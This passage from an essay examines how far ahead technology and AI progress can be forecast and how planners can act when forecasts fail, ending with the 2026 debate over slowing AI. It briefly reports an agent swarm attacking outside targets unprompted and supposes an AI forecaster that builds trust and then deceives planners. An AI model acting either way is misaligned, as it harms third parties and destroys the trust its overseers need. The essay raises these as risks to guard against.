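On nuclear weapons, the experts still had about 50% skill at 25 years. On borders, expertise made no difference, and everybody's skill fell from about 36% at ten years to 12% at 25. The same people, working at the same time, could therefore predict further ahead on one kind of political question than on the other. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores and extended it, which suggests that just after fifty years, forecasts about borders would be no better than answering 50% to everything. Useful skill would probably disappear sooner, because that answer always scores 0.25 and is much easier to beat than always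 answering with the actual frequency.

These results come from a small study. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and there were only four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". In Tetlock's earlier research on forecasts of one to five years, experts had trouble beating simple baselines on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

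In 1997, the forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Experts on nuclear proliferation said 5% on average, and the others said 13%. No such attack took place, so the experts got better scores. But if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on their 10- and 25-year forecasts together, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. People can build an excellent record by dismissing a danger, and the record won't reveal the mistake until the danger arrives. The sudden arrival of superintelligence would be an event of this kind, so good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence that forecasters would see it coming.

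### Dates for machine intelligence

In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when machines would reach human-level intelligence. More than a third were for dates 15 to 25 years ahead. People in different decades often expected to wait about equally long, whereas later forecasts should have given shorter waits if forecasters had been following the evidence towards a real date. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but the researcher Katja Grace later traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

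Until somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, every forecast of its arrival has either failed or cannot yet be scored. The record therefore looks bad even if some of the unscored forecasts are exactly right. Good predicted that one would be built in the twentieth century, but he called this only more likely than not. That left a large chance of being wrong, so this one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

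Vinge's forecast is harder to score. In 1993 he wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. No machine in 2023 came close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Vinge had predicted only that the means to create one would exist. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2029 with methods and chips that already existed in 2023, his forecast will have been correct.

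Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and the 2030 limit has not yet passed. By late 2026 machines did better than most people on many difficult tests, but none met Bostrom's definition. Vinge missed 2023 if it counts as a deadline for the machine itself, but if it counts as a predicted date under Mullins's rule, he gets a margin of nine years and can't fail before 2032. His range runs from 12 to 37 years ahead, so it covers the whole period that Armstrong and Sotala's forecasters favoured. Even if the event comes in 2030, one correct date would not be enough to distinguish his skill from luck, and it would not be evidence for his claim that the world would then become unpredictable.

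### AI progress since 2024

AI provides a quicker test, because researchers measure its progress every few months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Using data to December 2025, it estimated in "AI capabilities progress has sped up" that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, according to Epoch AI's "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). A forecast of no change would have been 17 points too low.

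On the same index, extrapolation would have missed an acceleration but still beaten a forecast of no change. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at roughly 8 points a year. Adding 8 points a year to GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 gives a forecast of about 154 for September 2026. That would have been 13 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 41 points too low.

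METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 89 days on data since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the figures for recent systems by up to 20%.

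These two rates soon lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies task length by 11, while an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by almost 300. In August 2025, GPT-5 could complete 214-minute tasks half the time. At the seven-month rate, that length would have grown to about six and a half hours by February 2026. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) gives about twelve hours for the company's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The forecast was too low by almost half after only six months, though again it was closer than a forecast of "no change".

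METR (May 2026) says in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A forecast of 40 hours for next year may be right, but nobody can score it until METR has longer tasks.

People who forecast AI by judgement have both underestimated and overestimated its progress. In "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...", the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says that recent results on standard tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. Two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, compared it with events in February 2026, in an assessment they updated that July, and found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario. Because there have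 been errors in both directions, later forecasters can't correct for them simply by raising their estimates.

All of these forecasts cover a few years at most. They show that people can often predict the direction of AI progress and sometimes its pace. They are too short to establish whether anyone will be able to forecast AI ten years ahead, or whether people used to be better at it.

### Curves and consequences

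Nearly all the successful forecasts so far have been of quantities that follow a curve, such as the price of a solar panel or a test score. The argument about knock-on effects is mainly about the consequences of technology. Someone who correctly predicted in 1908 how cheap cars would become could still have failed to foresee the spread of suburbs and the 1973 oil embargo.

The record for predicting consequences seems much worse, although the evidence is thin. *Futurism's Track Record* reviews many old predictions and concludes that futurists have been far better than educated people in general at saying what would become technically possible, though often too optimistic about dates. It also concludes that they showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. It offers these conclusions as impressions, not as the result of a count. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of election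 manipulation and AI companions show a similar pattern in the recent history of AI.

Mullins's figures only partly support the idea that consequences are harder to predict than machines. Her success rate for economic forecasts was half that for technology forecasts, but economic growth depends on much besides new technology, and more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general. Population forecasts had the highest success rate, at 41%, so forecasts about people aren't always worse than forecasts about machines.

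The consequences of a technology are probably harder to forecast than its price, partly because they depend on several trends at once and on how people respond. If an electricity company had known in 2013 exactly what solar panels would cost in 2030, it would still have needed other forecasts to decide whether to build a gas-fired power station. These include the price of batteries, the tariffs on imported panels and the number of customers who would put panels on their own roofs, all of which cheap panels affect. Researchers can test price forecasts thousands of times against old data, but they have no comparable collection of forecasts about effects like these.

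A poor record on consequences doesn't confirm the knock-on argument either. According to that argument, the range of prediction is getting shorter, but people seem to have been bad at foreseeing social consequences for as long as anyone has checked. Supporting the argument would require evidence that they have become worse.

### What a proper test would need

Nobody has carried out a test that could settle whether the prediction horizon for technology is shrinking. It would need several decades of forecasts on the same kinds of question, scored at the same lead times and against the same baselines. No such record exists for technology or its social effects. Weather services have one because they forecast the same quantities every day, which is how they know their horizon has grown.

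For costs, researchers could start with old data. Farmer and Lafond combined forecasts from different decades, but someone could instead compare the errors of forecasts from the 1960s with those from the 2000s. However, the two sets of forecasts would cover different technologies. Much of Farmer and Lafond's data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972 and stops there, so the comparison would partly be between plastics and computers.

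Testing how far ahead people can forecast the consequences of technology would require new forecasts. Each January, a panel could give probabilities for two hundred questions at lead times of one, two, five, ten and twenty years. Half might concern measurements, such as the price of a battery, and half consequences, such as the share of adults who work from home. The wording would have to remain usable for decades, which is difficult. Mullins found forecasts about the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which no longer exist, and about "gross national product", a measure that economists later replaced. A question about a particular test of AI similarly becomes useless once every system gets full marks.

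The choice of questions could decide the result, since easy questions favour believers in forecasting and impossible ones favour sceptics. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns nominating questions, and that each say in advance how far a given result would change its mind. They also recommend a finer probability scale. Their own forecasters had to choose between 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of the answers were zero, which makes it impossible to tell a remote danger from a negligible one.

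The panel's scores might also improve because its members had better tools, even as the world became harder to predict. To separate these effects, the organisers could also score one simple method that never changes, such as extending the trend of the last five years. If that method's forecasts got worse while the panel's got better, the world would probably have become harder to predict, but the forecasters would have improved by more than enough to offset this.

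Even a well-designed test would produce results late. If errors compound, as in the knock-on argument, long-range forecasts will deteriorate first, but they also take the longest to score. A panel that began in January 2027 would get its first ten-year scores in 2037, seven years after the end of Vinge's own range of dates. It could not compare its first ten years of such forecasts with the next ten until 2056.

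## What human planners can still do when prediction is short

Bostrom was right in 1998 that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards one version of it over another. For example, if passing a law on AI didn't change how likely any later world was, a legislator who cared only about the later world would have no reason to vote for or against the law.

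Influencing the future takes much less knowledge than forecasting it. A driver can fasten her seat belt without knowing whether she will crash today, because she knows it will probably help if she does.

### Acting without a forecast

Insurance works the same way, and reserves protect against a wider range of surprises. In 1975 Congress created a national reserve of crude oil. Presidents released oil from it during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Congress had prepared for these events without predicting any of them, because it needed to predict only that the country would keep burning oil and that supplies would sometimes fail.

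People can also put off choices that are hard to reverse. Suppose a hospital can buy a machine for $10 million, and within a year doctors will learn whether a new treatment makes it obsolete. The machine is worth $18 million to the hospital if it stays useful and $4 million if it doesn't, and the chances are even. Buying now gains $1 million on average. If the hospital instead pays the maker $0.5 million to hold the price for a year, and then buys only if the machine is still useful, it gains $3.5 million on average.

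Waiting is worthwhile only because the doctors learn something in time. If they knew no more after a year than before, the hospital would have wasted its half a million. Reserves and insurance also depend on a few predictions. Bostrom's challenge therefore applies only if people can no longer make even these modest predictions.

### Reasoning from physical limits

Some predictions don't depend on extrapolating trends because they concern what no technology can do. Nielsen gave several examples in the 1998 exchange. Under special relativity, faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, so physicists are confident that nobody will ever send one. A signal at light speed takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and sometimes more than twenty, so no mind on Earth, however intelligent, will be able to chat with someone on Mars without long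 pauses.

Researchers can find new limits in old theories, too. In 1982 two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that, under quantum mechanics, no machine can copy unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary program can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The input is a short description of a possibly enormous circuit, and the task is to work out what the circuit produces. If each extra symbol in the description doubled the work, a description 300 symbols long would take about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

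A limit can be useful to a planner. Full sunlight delivers about one kilowatt to each square metre, so panels covering a 20-square-metre roof will never produce more than about 20 kilowatts. An electrician who installs a cable for 20 kilowatts can be sure that better panels will never overload it. But the limit doesn't help predict whether the owner will buy any panels.

Physical laws exclude many futures, but they leave many more and give no reason to prefer one of them. In *Re: The Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing list message, a correspondent concludes from this that forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 are no better than forecasts made in 1898. Hanson replied that forecasters can become more accurate without excluding any future, by giving higher probabilities to the things that happen. He was right about how scoring works, but forecasters have to get those probabilities from something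 other than physical limits.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, used physical law to show what people could build. His method, which he called exploratory engineering, is to design a machine that nobody yet has the tools to make, relying only on well-tested science and leaving wide margins for error. If the calculations are correct, engineers with the right tools will be able to do at least that well. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a computer made of tiny rods that slide and block one another. He expected electronic computers of that size to be faster, but he could analyse a mechanical one with more confidence.

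The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar in 1903, when he calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space. The first satellite followed 54 years later, in 1957. Tsiolkovsky could show that spaceflight was possible, but he could not have used his equations to predict the launch date or the Cold War rivalry behind its funding. Nobody has yet built Drexler's computer. Experts can also disagree about what physical law allows, as the chemist Richard Smalley did when he argued that no machine could place atoms as freely as Drexler's plans required.

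### Economics and *The Age of Em*

Economics can narrow the possibilities further, because it concerns what people and companies have reason to do. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tries to use economics to forecast a strange world. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working copy on a computer. He calls the copy an "em", short for emulation. It thinks like the person it came from and can do the same office work.

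Suppose a skilled worker earns $50 an hour and running an em with the same skills costs $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy can earn $49 an hour from it, so people will keep copying until there are so many workers that the wage falls to nearly $1. Hanson concludes that ems would earn little more than the cost of running them, and that most would be copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people. They would think perhaps a thousand times as fast as humans and crowd into a few cities, because communication delays over long distances would seem very long to such fast minds. The economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans could not compete for jobs and would have to live on their investments.

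The conclusion about wages follows from supply and demand, and no past trend in wages points to it. But Hanson has found it harder to do without trends when estimating dates. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he argues that people's impatience normally limits how much they invest. If a technology offered high enough returns, people would invest nearly everything they had, and growth would depend on the world's total wealth. Economic theory describes the switch between these two modes, but Hanson used historical trends to estimate that it might come in about a century and a half.

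Critics of the book doubted that brain emulation would come before other kinds of AI, and events so far support them. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Hanson's details about ems' friendships and retirement may therefore never apply, but his argument about wages would apply to any program that can do a worker's whole job and costs little to copy.

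Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in 2016, thought Hanson's future was not strange enough. Ems have hobbies and fall in love because humans do, but owners under intense competition might edit these traits out. The economist Bryan Caplan expected the owners to select docile ems and treat them as slaves. Both objections concern what competition would do to the ems themselves. Economists can't settle this without knowing how far engineers can alter a mind and what the law lets owners do. A strict limit on copying, for example, would keep wages well above $1. Hanson's forecasts are therefore most useful when read as descriptions of where competition leads if nobody stops it.

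### Policies that work in many futures

Planners who can't tell which future is coming can look for a policy that does tolerably in most of them. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners using the method start with a policy instead of a forecast. A computer model runs the policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and the planners work out what the failures have in common. Then they revise the policy and run it again.

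The book applies the method to economic growth and pollution over a century. Every fixed policy the researchers tried, from staying on the present course to a crash programme of environmental controls, did badly in some futures. The most robust policy set a near-term target for pollution and relaxed it if meeting it proved too expensive.

Planners can compare policies by regret, the difference between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a city doesn't know whether families will still send their children to school in ten years. It can build a large school, build a small one that it can extend, or rent rooms. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

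| Policy | Many pupils | Some pupils | Hardly any pupils | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large school | 50 (0) | 50 (15) | 50 (40) | 40 |
| Small school, extendable | 60 (10) | 35 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Rented rooms | 90 (40) | 45 (10) | 10 (0) | 40 |

The rule selects the small school, even though that school is cheapest in only one of the three futures. A city that wanted only to minimize its highest possible cost would build the large school, which never costs more than $50 million.

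The planners can also work out what forecast would change their decision. If the first two futures are equally likely, renting has a lower average cost than the small school only when the chance of hardly any pupils exceeds 50%, so the planners don't have to know whether that chance is 5% or 30%. A short prediction horizon matters less for a decision like this than for one that depends on the exact number of pupils.

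An odd defect of minimax regret is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a developer offers to provide the school for $15 million if there are many pupils, $70 million if there are some and $75 million if there are hardly any. The city rejects the offer because its largest regret is $65 million. But the offer lowers the best possible cost in the first future from $50 million to $15 million, which raises the small school's largest regret to $45 million and leaves the large school's at $40 million. The rule now selects the large school instead of the small one.

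The method also depends on which futures the planners include, and they can't include a future that nobody has imagined. A disaster that ruins every policy equally doesn't affect the choice, because the regret is zero for all of them. If superintelligent machines took over the city's land, for example, the size of its school would not matter. Planners who worry about that future have to add a policy that could prevent it.

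### Asking machines for forecasts

Planners would need fewer of these methods if machines could forecast better than people, and in 2026 some machines came close to the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July by the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the institute's forecasting test could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

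AI systems have also competed directly with people. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

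Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the July comparison used human predictions from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that the statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Wilson's comparison avoids the problem because his professionals answered the same questions as the bots.

Another objection is that AI forecasts may add little to the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on the answer to a question. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because about 26 of 527 forecasters would seem to succeed by luck at the usual 5% level. An AI that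 does no better than the market price is of little use to a planner who can look up the price, but it could still help with the many questions that have no market.

For planning, lead time matters more than any of this. Good Judgment explains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest lead times. Researchers can avoid waiting for answers by asking an AI about events that have already happened, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. For example, the AI may have read who won an election during its training.

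Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to traffic if the city builds a tunnel. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If voters tend to elect the opposition during a recession, an opposition victory will predict a weak economy without having caused it. The Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can't replay a country's history, but they can replay a saved game with one decision changed and measure the difference.

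Alexander adds that human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and in September OpenAI claimed that its model had solved one. One miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But it's a bad sign that so many misses are in the same direction, on the subject that matters most to anyone planning for a singularity.

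A planner would want to check an AI's forecasts before relying on them. Suppose an AI improves on a baseline's Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the improvement varies by about 0.2 from question to question. The planner would need roughly 400 questions to distinguish this skill from luck. A city might collect that many answers about next month's traffic within a few years, but never about the effects of its transport projects after twenty years.

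Checking is harder still if the AI has goals of its own. It could be honest about 400 small questions and then mislead people about a large one where it had something to gain. If every city used the same AI, all of them would make the same mistake at once. Human planners can use an AI forecaster as one of their methods, so a good one would make the future less opaque to them, but only on questions where they have reason to trust it.

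### Collingridge's dilemma

Even planners who can see a problem coming may see it too late to do much about it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

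Companies began using chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators around 1930, partly because these gases were much less poisonous than the ones they replaced. Nobody published the theory that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, and by then they were in spray cans, air conditioners and foam all over the world. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and later agreed to end it. Phasing out CFCs was slow, but it was possible because chemists could develop substitutes.

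A shorter prediction horizon makes the dilemma worse. Suppose a new technology starts to cause serious harm 15 years after its launch but becomes very hard to change after 10. Forecasters who can see eight years ahead will foresee the harm in year 7, which leaves three years to act. If they can see only three years ahead, they will foresee it in year 12, two years too late.

Faster change leaves planners less time to act, even if forecasters can foresee as many developments as before. If those developments came ten times as fast, the forecasters with the longer horizon would give about four months' warning instead of three years'. A legislature that still takes two years to pass a law would act too late.

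Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies easy to correct, for instance by not depending on a single one. The other remedy is to slow the technology down.

### The case for slowing AI

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that AI systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people can understand or control. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "deliberately" pacing AI, so that people would have that option when they needed it. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

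Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the company Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

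Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand, so he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is an answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since it implies that delay helps most when people can already study the problem and can still fix it.

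Dario Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

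These measures would gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day period throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The estimates come from a model of AI progress and are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, the extra time could be valuable to people testing a new AI model for faults, but would make almost no difference to a city that needs four years to build a school.

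Lifland therefore wants a much longer delay. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a delay would require an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also stresses the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

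Others object to the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but does not think the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone other than Amodei should write the rules, because a leader may gain from rules that stop others catching up. This does not affect whether his account of the risk is correct. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence.

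Even companies that want to slow down may be unable to do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If only one slows down, the other can take its customers, so each does better by racing whatever its rival does, and they both race. An enforceable agreement could remove this incentive. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

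Governments face the same problem. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back AI in China. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might help them verify a limit on development later, though it doesn't set one.

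### What to prepare early

If nobody slows AI down, planners will have to decide which problems to work on before progress accelerates. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term future, address this question in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the historical speed, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would take less than four months. The Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, and leaders would still need to sleep.

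In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect rapid AI-driven progress to bring a quick series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who no longer need human soldiers or officials, claims to resources in space, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration.

Planners can leave some of this work until later, when AI will be able to help with it. Lawyers in 2026 would probably waste their time drafting detailed safety rules for a machine that nobody has invented, when in a few years an AI that understands the machine might help them write better rules in an afternoon. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other work has to start early, either because it takes a long time or because the chance to do it will disappear. For example, checks on who controls the most capable systems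 have to be in place before any group can use those systems to seize power, because a group that had already done so wouldn't accept them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want officials to understand AI and to have good AI tools for making decisions before the fastest changes begin.

This advice requires hardly any forecasts with dates, but it does depend on predicting the order of events. Diplomats lose little by delaying a treaty on asteroid mining if AI that can help negotiate it arrives before anyone can mine an asteroid. If mining starts first, they will have to negotiate with companies that already have assets to lose.
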